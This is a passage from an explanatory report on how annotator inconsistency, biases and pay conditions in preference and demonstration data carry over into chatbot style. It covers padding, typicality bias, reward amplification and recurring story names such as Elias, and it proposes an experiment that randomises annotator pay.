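| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
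| Factual questions | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Moral or political questions | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Requests to write or make something | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

The neat split between types of message is weaker evidence than it looks. Ghafouri and colleagues called a case a non-attitude largely because they couldn't imagine a preference about it, and they had already decided that greetings gave people little to prefer. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores. They selected only inconsistent cases, so the 57% of these that they called non-attitudes can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

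Some of the scores may also have more ordinary explanations. After the opening message, PRISM showed people two replies at a time from the same model. Two short replies could easily be identical, so some of the 44 cases may come from a person setting the two sliders differently on one screen. People may also have scored a greeting relative to the replies beside it. Kirk and colleagues expected the sliders to introduce some noise. Someone doing just enough to finish could also have given scores of 10, 50 and 100 while barely looking at the replies.

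A change in scores doesn't necessarily change a preference label. Someone who rates two replies 80 and 40 one day and 60 and 20 the next still prefers the first reply, even though both scores fell by 20 points. The 44 cases show that individual ratings can be very unstable, but we can't infer from them how often annotators would reverse a comparison.

### Similar requests, different harm ratings

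PluriHarms annotators never rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues examined seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three of the pairs to be the same request in different words. On these three pairs, an annotator's two scores differed by no more than 15 points in 70.8% of cases and by more than 30 in 16.7%. One annotator gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

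The two reactor requests may not have seemed equivalent to annotators. The one that mentioned ignoring alarms had an average rating of 80, and the one that mentioned maximising power had an average of 65. Annotators were more consistent on an easy case, where 89% gave similar scores to two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. This may also reflect how closely the researchers had matched the wording.

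For the remaining four pairs in Ghafouri and colleagues' study, a single researcher decided in advance which prompt was more harmful, for example because it asked for more graphic detail. In 7.9% of cases, annotators rated the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points higher. Some of these reversals are hard to explain as a considered judgment, but others may reflect disagreement with the researcher's decision.

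### The 13-point gap and the judgments that flipped

To see whether inconsistency affected the overall results, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each annotator and theme with at least five ratings, the researchers then calculated

inconsistency = (variance of ratings within the theme) / (average variance in random sets of the same annotator's ratings).

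A ratio of 1 means that the annotator's ratings varied as much within the theme as in a random set. Most annotators had ratios below 1, so their judgments had some structure. Annotators in the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher, on average, than those in the less consistent half.

This figure is the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators, though the paper's abstract describes it as the effect of removing inconsistent annotators. Since every annotator rated every prompt, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points.

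The measure may also make careful annotators look less consistent. A privacy theme could include both a harmless question about school records and a request for help with stalking. An annotator who rated these very differently would have more varied ratings than one who considered the whole subject dangerous. The stricter annotators' higher consistency may therefore mean that they rated everything in a theme alike, not that they would give the same prompt the same rating twice.

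Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes whether the majority classifies a prompt as harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This figure comes from simulations in which they repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Panels of the more consistent annotators gave a different result from panels drawn from everyone for 17 prompts, and panels of the less consistent annotators did so for 11.

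If the simulations used all 150 prompts, 17 flips would be 11.3% and the two counts together would be 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine the effects of removing each half. A high rate is also more likely in this dataset because its designers deliberately included prompts that divide people. When opinion is evenly split, replacing one or two members of a panel of five can change the majority.

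Still, the results suggest that filtering out inconsistent annotators can skew a dataset. Removing the less consistent half here would have made the dataset stricter about harm. A developer also couldn't easily predict whom the filter would remove, because age, education, politics and other traits explained little of the variation in inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test whether filtering produces a better reward model.

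They reused existing data and didn't vary pay either, so their results can't show whether piece rates, higher wages or more time would change how stable people's judgments are.

### A preference for familiar text

Labels can also be stable but reflect something other than the quality a developer wants to measure. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that annotators favour familiar, predictable text, which they call typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge easily processed statements as more truthful. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the reward for reply y to prompt x is

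r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log q₀(y | x) + noise,

where r_true is the reply's real usefulness and q₀ is the probability that a pretrained model assigns to it. If α is above zero, annotators reward a reply for being predictable as well as useful.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each reply separately for correctness and helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, then measured how predictable each reply was, per token, to two large pretrained models. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, both far too large to be due to chance. If two replies would otherwise be equally likely to get the higher helpfulness rating, the one that is one standard deviation more predictable would get it about 59% of the time.

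The pattern also appeared in four other preference datasets, where the preferred reply was the more predictable one in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and model. But people provided all the labels in only two of the four, and Zhang and colleagues couldn't match the replies for correctness.

Matching replies for correctness rules out one explanation for why annotators preferred the predictable ones, but leaves several others. A correct reply can still be clumsy, incomplete or off the point, and a pretrained model may assign such text a low probability. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that quality falls at both ends of the likelihood range, and that making a model choose less likely words produces incoherence more than novelty. Annotators may therefore have preferred the predictable replies because they were better written.

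Length is another possible explanation. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) notes that earlier research found correlations between length and preference labels. Longer replies may also be more predictable per token, since later words have more context before them. A better test would use pairs of replies that were the same length and that independent judges considered equally clear, complete and correct, but with one phrased more familiarly.

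Even if annotators are biased toward familiar text, they may sincerely prefer it. Someone who wants career advice may reasonably prefer a plain suggestion to a strange one. The label is misleading only if the developer treats it as evidence that the plain suggestion is more useful, or that people would always want the familiar answer.

### When annotators share a state of mind

The same person may also judge differently when tired or upset. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesise that prolonged stress could lead annotators to favour replies that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation. On the career prompt, for example, an annotator worn out by their own job might prefer a sympathetic reply over one with useful advice.

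They have no direct evidence that this happens to people who compare chatbot replies. Most of the evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators and safety labellers, who see violent and abusive material. Annotators who move between the two jobs might carry that strain into preference work, and others might encounter distressing prompts in the preference work itself. How often either happens is unknown.

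Their model shows why it would matter. Let p₀ be the chance that an annotator prefers the first reply under ordinary conditions, f the share of labels from annotators under strain, and δ the change in that chance caused by the strain. The average chance becomes

p̄ = (1 − f)p₀ + f(p₀ + δ) = p₀ + fδ.

Suppose that annotators would normally be evenly split between two replies, that a fifth of labels come from people under strain, and that strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the sympathetic reply. The expected share of labels favouring that reply is then p̄ = 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.53. With 100 independent labels, the measured share would typically be about 5 points away from 53%. Collecting 10,000 labels would reduce this random error to about half a point, but the measured share would still be centred on 53% rather than 50%.

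The shift remains because it goes in the same direction for many people, even if they never influence one another. If their states varied independently, with some leaning towards sympathy and others leaning equally far from it, the average δ would be zero and the effects would tend to cancel out.

Separately, correlation between annotators makes the average less precise. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example with 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 who share working conditions. With a correlation of 0.1 within groups, the 1,000 labels are about as informative as 48 independent ones. All these numbers are illustrative, and no one has measured the real ones for preference annotators.

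Their audit plan starts by testing models on 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral information, and situations where a model might either offer support or refuse to help. Software would measure features such as how soon a reply validates the user's feelings and how much validation it gives before suggesting anything practical. If the hypothesis is right, these features should be concentrated in replies to distressed users, whereas general training for a warm tone should affect all replies similarly.

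That comparison couldn't identify the cause, because a developer may deliberately train a model to be gentler with distressed users. The proposed pilot also uses versions of the open model Tulu 3, for which GPT-4o judged the newly generated comparisons instead of human annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the pilot only as a test of the measurements. A direct test of their hypothesis would need companies' records of what each annotator had seen and when, or an experiment that randomly assigned people to different working conditions. The hypothesis would lose support if labels stayed stable over an annotator's shift once researchers accounted for changes in topic, model and guidelines.

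### How much can statistics repair?

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons work well. If one reply answers the question and the other is nonsense, most annotators will clearly prefer the first and record that correctly. The doubts apply mainly to close calls and to judgments about harm, politics, tone and emotional support, where annotators are more likely to form an opinion on the spot or interpret the question differently.

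Random answers also do less damage than systematic ones. If 20% of labels are coin flips and 80% of the rest favour one reply, that reply still gets 74% of all labels. The reward model will understate how strongly people prefer it but still rank it first.

More elaborate noise models could also estimate each annotator's reliability and each comparison's difficulty. If someone with a constructed preference picks A three times out of four, it is reasonable to treat that as a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that such models don't distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from a choice that depends on wording or order.

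I think noise models can handle much of the random variation, but they can't identify a shift that annotators share from the labels alone. If 53% of annotators choose the sympathetic reply, people in general may slightly prefer sympathy, or they may be evenly split and the shared shift may have added three points. The data fits both explanations equally well. To tell them apart, a developer needs labels collected under different conditions or other information about the annotators.

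### Asking again, and letting people decline

The cheapest check is to repeat some items. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, preferably in another session and with at least 20 other items in between. They calculate that 500 repeats would add $250 to a project with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each. For important datasets, they suggest also rewording 10% to 15% of items without changing their meaning, then checking whether the answers change. In the most thorough version, the same annotators redo 20% to 30% of the items one or two weeks later and are also interviewed about how they interpret the criteria.

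Repeats are better at revealing problems in a whole dataset than at judging individuals. If an annotator picks reply A with probability q each time, independently, the chance of giving the same answer twice is

q² + (1 − q)².

An annotator who chooses at random will give the same answer to a repeated comparison 50% of the time, and one who picks A three times out of four will do so 62.5% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but with 20, the measured rate will typically be off by about 11 points, nearly as much as the 12.5-point gap between these two annotators. A developer who dismissed annotators for a low rate would lose some with weak but real preferences.

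Consistency doesn't prove good judgment, either. An annotator who always picks the longer reply will pass every repeat, so paying for consistency would have the same weakness as peer prediction. It is safer to keep repeats separate from pay and use them to find unclear questions and estimate how much to trust the labels.

A developer can also let people say they have no preference. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), six annotators compared pairs of images and could choose "tie/no clear preference" when both images matched a description equally well or badly. Most pairs of annotators still agreed moderately or substantially. In PRISM, participants could mark specific statements about a reply as not applicable, but they were still asked for an overall score.

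"About the same" and "cannot judge" should be separate options. An annotator who understands two medical replies and finds them equally good has given the developer a useful judgment, whereas one who doesn't know enough medicine to compare them has shown that someone else should do the task. Harvey and colleagues list impossibility as a separate source of annotation problems, alongside error, ambiguity, subjectivity and the annotator's identity, because each calls for a different remedy.

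Annotators may choose "no preference" or "cannot judge" to avoid work. Requiring a short explanation for these answers would discourage that, but it would also push annotators with no preference towards inventing one. A developer could instead pay the same for every answer and send a sample of the "cannot judge" cases to other annotators. If they can't judge them either, the problem is probably the question.

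## What a model trained on this data takes over

Repeated items and a "no preference" button would catch some of these problems, but others will usually still be in the data when a developer starts training. Suppose a project sets a 150-word minimum for the career prompt, which leads annotators to pad short lists. They pad 30% of the demonstrations, and the other 70% end after the fifth idea.

### How the padding gets into the model

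Supervised fine-tuning treats padding like any other text. After the fifth idea, the next item is either the marker that ends the reply or a word like "Remember" that begins the padding. If the model gives padding a probability of s, its average loss at this point is

L(s) = −0.3 log s − 0.7 log(1 − s).

The loss is 0.76 when s is 0.1, 0.61 when s is 0.3, and 0.69 when s is 0.5. It is lowest at 0.3, where its slope, −0.3/s + 0.7/(1 − s), equals zero. A perfect imitator that draws its replies at random from these probabilities therefore pads 30% of the time.

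The model also pads where the annotators did, because the probability of each word depends on the reply so far, and in the demonstrations padding follows short lists. It would in effect learn the 150-word minimum, although no user had asked for one.

The same arithmetic applies to every other regularity in p(y | x, c), including annotation artifacts. Models can detect fairly subtle ones. For example, classifiers predicted labels from crowdworkers' sentences alone, and BERT identified individual writers.

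Training a model on an annotator's words does not give it the annotator's knowledge. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it warned that supervised training can mislead a model, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows rather than what the demonstrator knows. If doctors state drug doses confidently in their demonstrations, a model may learn to do the same whether or not it has learned the correct doses.

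### From 30% to almost none or almost all

Developers often make a chatbot favour likely words more strongly than its probabilities imply. They do this by lowering a setting called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example, the padded share becomes

0.3^(1/T) / (0.3^(1/T) + 0.7^(1/T)).

If 30% of annotators padded their answers, a chatbot that learned to match them would pad 30% of its answers at a temperature of 1 and about 20% at 0.6. As the temperature approaches zero, the chatbot always chooses the likelier option, so it would never pad, whereas it would always pad if 70% of annotators had done so.

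A habit can dominate a chatbot's replies even if it appears in only a minority of the training replies. Suppose 30% of the training replies open with the same sentence, copied from the guidelines, and the other 70% open in a hundred different ways. The copied sentence is then by far the most likely opening, so a chatbot that always chose the most likely opening would use it every time.

Reinforcement learning can also push the share up. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, give the standard formula for the model that best balances reward against the penalty for drifting from its starting point:

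π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

where π_ref is the fine-tuned model, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If every padded reply scores d points more than an unpadded one, training multiplies the odds of padding by exp(d/β). Suppose that annotators would pick the padded reply 55% of the time, perhaps because it looks more thorough. This corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2.

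| How the developer gets replies | Share padded |
|---|---|
| Random draws from the fine-tuned model | 30% |
| Temperature of 0.6 | 20% |
| Always the likelier option | 0% |
| Reward favours padding by 0.2, β = 1 | 34% |
| Reward favours padding by 0.2, β = 0.1 | 76% |
| Reward favours padding by 0.2, β = 0.05 | 96% |
| Reward penalises padding by 0.2, β = 0.1 | 5% |

When the penalty for moving away from the original model is weak, a slight annotator preference becomes something the chatbot does nearly every time. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains a model on preference labels without a separate reward model, optimises the same objective and can amplify a preference in the same way.

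OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's wordiness to this kind of process. It said that its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and that training had also over-optimised for their preferences. The explanation is plausible, but it leaves open whether the trainers were judging in a hurry or sincerely liked the longer answers.

### Errors that cancel and habits that don't

Imitation alone doesn't remove random errors. If each of 100 annotators ends replies with a different sign-off, a model that imitates them well will use each one about 1% of the time. The sign-offs disappear only if the developer then favors common outputs, for example by lowering the sampling temperature. Random mistakes in preference labels can cancel out more directly because a reward model pools many labels.

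If all 100 annotators copy "I hope this helps!" from a sample reply, collecting more demonstrations from them will not average the phrase out. Sampling at a lower temperature makes the phrase more common if it was already the most likely ending, and a reward model trained on the same annotators' choices may also give higher scores to replies that include it.

Random error in fitting models can leave them slightly less varied, on average, than the annotators, even when the errors cancel out in the average share of padded replies. Skobelev and colleagues measure variety by the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt match, so a higher chance means less variety. If we count only whether a reply is padded, this chance is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58 for annotators who pad 30% of the time. Suppose one developer's small sample produces a model that pads 20% of the time and another's produces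 one that pads 40%. The models still pad 30% of the time on average, but their chances of a match are 0.68 and 0.52, which average 0.60, slightly above the annotators' 0.58.

Systematic error can outweigh this effect, and it can raise or lower the model's variety. A model that initially spreads its probabilities too widely will be more varied than the annotators until it has been trained on enough of their replies. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the difference between the model's chance of a match and the data's can't exceed √KL, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data's distribution to the model's. As fine-tuning brings that divergence towards zero, the model's variety must approach that of the data.

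They tested this on four small chatbot models from Google and Alibaba, which they trained to answer questions from three large opinion surveys as people from particular demographic groups would. Before training, three of the models were too uniform: their typical chance of a match was 1.6 to 2.9 times that of real respondents. After about 3,000 training examples, all four models were within 10% of the human figure on all three surveys. The model that started closest to the human figure got worse before it improved, reaching 2.22 times that figure on one survey.

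In a second test, the same models learned from people's solutions to programming problems. Before this training, two wrote more varied programs than people do and two wrote less varied ones. Training moved all four towards the human level of variety.

None of this data came from annotators writing chatbot replies, and most of it consisted of choices from a short list of answers. The experiments show that fine-tuning doesn't have to narrow a model's output, but they also imply that a model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset would copy it faithfully. Survey answers include some satisficing, and a model that matched the respondents perfectly would reproduce it too.

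### When more data makes a model less varied

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) asked models for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and measured how much the characters, places and genres varied. The more closely a model fitted its fine-tuning data, the less varied its stories were, and adding more fine-tuning examples made them less varied still.

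The two findings are compatible if the fine-tuning data was less varied than what the model had learned from the web. Larger models fit the data more closely, which would also explain why larger pretrained models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones but became less varied after fine-tuning.

Springer and colleagues tested the explanation by changing what the model could learn from the data. They put labels for attributes such as topic and setting before documents during pretraining and before replies during fine-tuning. In fine-tuning, the model learned how to write a reply that fitted its label but not which labels to choose. On the story test, this method closed about 85% of the gap in variety between a fine-tuned model and its pretrained version. This is good evidence that a model takes over a dataset's choice of subjects as well as its writing style.

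But a narrow dataset doesn't have to come from annotators. Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared two versions trained in the same stages but on different data. They generated 16 replies to each prompt and measured how much the replies differed in meaning.

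The version called Think first learned from about 2.3 million replies by two other models, and this step removed 62% of the pretrained model's variety. The version called Instruct learned from a wider range of sources, including several OpenAI models, and was 38% below the pretrained model after the same step. It then lost 23 points in DPO, while Think lost only 4. Both finished with little more than a third of the original variety. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's training started from the fine-tuned Think model. Still, both models lost most of their variety while learning largely from text written by other models, so annotators' pay can't be a general explanation for chatbots' uniform replies.

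Losing variety doesn't always hurt users. On creative writing prompts, an AI judge preferred stories from the final Think and Instruct models to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. A third version, trained without supervised fine-tuning or DPO, kept nearly all of its variety in these stories, but the judge preferred its stories to the pretrained model's only about half the time.

### What pretraining limits

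A few thousand demonstrations are a tiny addition to trillions of words. As a rough analogy, suppose that pretraining counts for as much as m demonstrations in which a share s₀ is padded. After n real demonstrations with a padded share s, the model pads

(m·s₀ + n·s) / (m + n)

of its replies. If s₀ is 5%, s is 30% and m is 1,000, then 500 demonstrations raise the share to about 13%, and 10,000 raise it to about 28%. Real training doesn't follow this formula, and m would depend on settings such as how many times the developer goes through the data. But it illustrates why a small dataset may only partly change a habit. Pretraining also affects how far a new habit spreads. If annotators padded only career advice, whether the model also pads answers about tax depends on how similar the two kinds of question look to it.

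Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether pretraining or fine-tuning has more influence on a model's cognitive biases. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, on both their own and each other's datasets, and repeated every combination three times with different random settings. They then measured 32 biases. In a test for anchoring, for example, they checked whether a model allocated more money after a question that mentioned 74%.

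Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. Versions of two other pretrained models, Llama 2 and Mistral, showed the same pattern. But in their main experiment, Itzhak and colleagues saved computing power by using a method that adjusts far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. They also measured decisions rather than writing, and fine-tuning may change padding and polite openings more easily than a tendency to anchor on a number.

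### Chatbots' style and human style

The best-known comparison of style, *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024), used about 12,000 texts by people, including news articles, fiction, academic papers and podcast transcripts. The researchers gave models roughly the first 500 words of each text, asked them to write the next 500 in the same style, and compared the results with the original continuation.

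Instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to answer questions and follow requests, wrote in a dense style full of nouns. OpenAI's GPT-4o used present participle clauses, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring", 5.3 times as often as people did. It used "camaraderie" 162 times as often, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. The version of Meta's Llama 3 released without instruction tuning used most grammatical features at close to human rates.

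That contrast makes pretraining text an unlikely source of the style, so it probably came from a later stage of training. Meta and OpenAI don't document their tuning in detail, which Reinhart and colleagues say prevents them from identifying the cause more precisely. Annotators may have written in this style, or preferred it when comparing replies. The developers may have asked for it, or trained on text from another model that had it. The subject matter of the training data could also be the cause, because a model that has mostly learned to explain and summarise may keep writing that way when asked for dialogue. The instruction-tuned models also used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people did, and company policy is the obvious explanation for that difference.

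The study compares a model's output with ordinary human writing, which is roughly p(y | x, c*) in this report's notation. To show that the model inherited its style from annotators, researchers would also need a sample of the annotators' own text, p(y | x, c). Even if that text were full of participle clauses, they would still have to show that the annotators wrote that way because of their pay.

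Newer studies confirm that the difference persists but don't explain it. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that the models it tested overused participle clauses and nouns made from verbs or adjectives in every kind of text, except that one family of models didn't overuse them in creative writing. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models from 2025 used less varied grammar and vocabulary than older models or English news articles.

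Fine-tuning can also remove a habit. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), a study of why chatbots use so many em dashes, had the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 write essays on ten topics. The pretrained version used four em dashes in about 8,200 words, and the instruction-tuned version used none in about 9,200. Four dashes are too few to prove much, but the instruction-tuned version also used fewer formatting marks, 5 compared with 28. Meta's tuning data, whatever it contained, did not make every typical chatbot habit more common.

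### Do annotators prefer "nuanced"?

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested people's preferences directly, so their study gives closer evidence of the role of annotators. They first had a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 complete 9,853 medical abstracts. The pretrained version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the instruction-tuned version used it 51.4 times. The lower rate reflects only one or two uses, so the size of the increase is uncertain. But 814 words were significantly more common in the instruction-tuned version's text, and all but one of them were also more common there than in the real abstracts.

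Then they generated pairs of abstracts with the same content and similar length, one with many of these words and one with few. They recruited 400 people through Prolific, mostly from Africa, because technology companies often hire annotators in lower-income countries. Participants chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

Juzek and Ward report that the 52.4% share is significantly different from an even split, using a test that treats all 4,039 ratings as independent. Their second analysis, which allows for the same people rating many pairs, gave the same share. Its published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the true preference could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 56%. The highly significant result from this analysis shows only that the share differs from zero.

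If the 52.4% preference for the wordier abstract is real, it is large enough to matter. By the formula for reward optimisation, it would multiply the odds of that abstract by nearly seven when β is 0.05. But participants chose the wordier abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", which is a problem for this explanation. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off.

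The study leaves open why annotators might like such words. Younger people or speakers of particular varieties of English may favour them, or annotators who are skimming unfamiliar text may take them as a sign of quality. Only the skimming explanation has much to do with pay, since people who earn by the item have more reason to skim. The experiment couldn't test it, because everyone earned about $15 an hour. It also excluded 158 people for failing attention checks and 18 more for answering too fast. These exclusions make the ratings more reliable, but they remove the people most likely to have been skimming.

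*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) extends the argument from single words to a construction, the emphatic correction "It's not X, it's Y". The paper describes this as an inference, because its measurements compare people with instruction-tuned models and include no pretrained model to show when the pattern began.

### Elias in the lighthouse

Outside researchers can search Olmo 3's training data for the origin of a habit, which they can't do for most commercial models. Hamilton and Mimno (2026) used Olmo 3 in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* to investigate why chatbots tell such similar stories.

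Four models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute, were asked to write a story, with no further instructions. Of the 20,000 stories, 51% mentioned a lighthouse and 26.5% had a character called Elias. At least one of 11 words, including these two and "Elara", "keeper" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Elias" was about 900 times as common in the stories as in published novels.

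Hamilton and Mimno then searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data. Of 78,958 stories, 3,053 contained at least one of the 11 words. The share was 3% in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8% in the DPO data and about 11% in the reinforcement learning data. These stories were a small minority, so the model greatly amplified the proportions in its data.

The 3,053 documents have not been shown to be the source of the habit. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) describes Hamilton and Mimno's result as an end-to-end attribution, but their own conclusion is more cautious, and the evidence supports it. The 11 words include "baker" and "mayor", so many of the documents may have nothing to do with lighthouses. "Lighthouse" was only about twice as common in these stories as in novels (10.1 uses per million words compared with 5.5), while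 "Elara" was much more common. No one removed the documents and retrained the model to see whether Elias disappeared.

The developers' own report, *Olmo 3* (2025), identifies who wrote the prompts and replies. Many of the prompts came from people, including about 83,000 from WildChat that were used in the smaller Think model's supervised fine-tuning. But DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, wrote the replies to the chat prompts, and another model, QwQ-32B, wrote the replies to prompts with precise instructions.

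In the DPO data for the Think models, a large Qwen model wrote every preferred reply and a much smaller one wrote every rejected reply. The developers assumed that the stronger model's reply was better, so they assigned the preference labels without anyone comparing the replies.

Annotators could still have influenced the stories indirectly, if DeepSeek R1 or the Qwen models learned from replies that people wrote or chose. No public record would let a researcher trace that influence back to a paid task.

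Hamilton and Mimno suggest instead that training may have steered the model towards harmless stories, since many of the others in the data involved copyrighted characters or adult content. The developers' filtering could also have contributed. When they prepared chat prompts for reinforcement learning, they found that a few characters dominated, including one named Natsuki who appeared 1,284 times, so they limited each character to ten appearances. This was a sensible way to balance the dataset, but it also reduced how often the model saw names other than ones like Elias.

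The habit also seems to be more than a fixed list of favourite names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested 20 models and found that forbidding the usual names made new ones common instead. This fits a model that strongly favours its most likely option, whatever that is.

### A habit with a known cause

In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI investigated why its chatbots kept mentioning goblins. It found that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. A "Nerdy" personality that users could select produced only 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

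OpenAI's researchers compared replies that mentioned goblins or similar creatures with replies to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to replies with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. Goblins then became more common even in replies without that personality. OpenAI also found many mentions of these creatures in the supervised fine-tuning data for a later model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewards a playful phrase, the model uses the phrase more, and the developer then fine-tunes on the model's own replies.

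In this case, the company chose a style, a reward pushed the model beyond it, and model-written data may have passed the result on to the next model. OpenAI does not attribute this to annotators' pay. Someone who saw only the finished chatbot might have guessed that annotators liked goblins, the same kind of guess people make about "delve".

### Randomising pay and training on the results

None of these studies varied what annotators earned, so they cannot show what effect, if any, pay has on a model's style. Researchers could test this by having the same people answer the same prompts under randomly assigned pay and rules, then training a separate model on each set of replies.

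A simple version would have two kinds of pay and two length rules, giving four datasets. Writers would earn either $1 per accepted reply or $15 an hour, which are equal at four minutes per reply, and would have either a 150-word minimum or none. Each writer would work under all four combinations in random order, and each prompt would get four replies, one under each combination, from four different writers. Some writers might carry habits from one combination to the next, so the researchers should also compare only the replies that people wrote under their first combination.

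Writers on piece rates may use chatbots more, which would be a real effect of pay but a different one from hasty writing. The researchers would need to record typing to tell the two apart. They should also keep the replies that reviewers reject. They could then train one model on all the replies and another on only the accepted ones, to measure how pay changes writing and how much of that change remains after review.

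All the models should start from the same pretrained model, preferably one whose pretraining data is public, and train on the same number of replies with the same settings. Itzhak and colleagues crossed two factors and repeated each training run, which makes their experiment a good precedent. Without repeats, a difference between two models could be due to the random order of the examples.

The main result would be how much of a difference between datasets reaches the models. For the share of padded replies, this is

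(model trained on piece-rate data − model trained on hourly data) / (piece-rate annotators − hourly annotators).

A ratio of 1 would mean that the models reproduced the whole difference, a ratio of 0 would mean that they reproduced none of it, and a ratio above 1 would mean that training amplified it. Suppose annotators padded 30% of replies on piece rates and 10% on hourly pay, and the models trained on their data padded 45% and 12%. The ratio would be the models' difference of 33 points divided by the annotators' difference of 20, or 1.65. Measuring the ratio with random draws, at a low temperature, and again after reward optimisation would show which step caused the amplification.

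Preference labels need a separate test, in which the same people would compare the same pairs of replies, sometimes paid by the comparison and sometimes by the hour. Researchers would train a reward model on each set of labels, then use each reward model to optimise a copy of the same starting model. If skimming explains the preference for words like "nuanced", the model optimised using labels paid by the comparison should use such words more often than the other model.

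Two additions would help test the rival explanations. Training a model on a chatbot's replies to the same prompts would show whether model-written data has a larger effect than pay. Comparing the model's replies with ones people wrote to real requests for advice, with no dataset in mind, would show whether a change in pay brings the model closer to c* or only makes it different.

The writing wouldn't be very expensive. Writing 3,000 replies for each of the four datasets, at four minutes per reply, would take 800 hours and cost about $12,000 before platform fees and reviewers' time. Skobelev and colleagues needed about 3,000 examples for multiple-choice answers, so training on long replies might take more examples.

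Such an experiment would show how pay can affect a model, but not how it affected the models people use now. To study those, a developer could compare old batches of data that it paid for in different ways. But it probably paid more for harder tasks and more experienced writers, so it would have to separate the effect of pay from the effects of the task and the writer.

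## Which human behaviour an AI should imitate

If a developer ran the experiment on pay and found that hourly wages made a chatbot's career advice sound more like a friend's, they would still have to decide whether that was an improvement. Some people who type the career prompt want a friend's candour, and others want a professional's advice.

The case against imitating paid data goes like this:

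1. Imitating humans is attractive because it copies people as they are.
2. The data shows people doing a paid task.
3. People behave differently in that task, in ways that matter.
4. Therefore, a model that matches the data does not match humans.

### How far the argument holds

Imitation is attractive partly because many people can give an example of good advice, though nobody can write down a complete rule for it. But developers rarely want an assistant to behave as people typically do. People on the web guess, insult one another and give up halfway through a problem, and a pretrained model can reproduce any of these behaviours. OpenAI paid for InstructGPT's demonstrations because it wanted better behaviour than this. The first claim therefore suits a model meant to simulate the public better than an assistant.

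The second claim is true of annotators' demonstrations and preference labels. Christiano (2016) pointed out in *How common is imitation?* that object recognition systems copy the people who label pictures and translation systems copy translators, though few researchers thought of this as imitation. Most of those labellers and translators were presumably doing their jobs. But the web text that gives a model most of its ability comes largely from people who weren't paid to train an AI, and other models now write many of the example replies.

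The evidence that people behave differently in paid tasks is uneven. Instructions and format clearly change what people write. In one experiment, the form of pay changed how fast and how accurately workers marked graphs, but the experiment didn't measure whether their writing became less natural. Whether a difference matters also depends on the product. A booking system can work well even if the people playing customers in its training data copied words from a brief, as long as it learns to pick out the date and the city. But an AI adviser trained on replies from people who couldn't ask questions may never ask users what has gone wrong.

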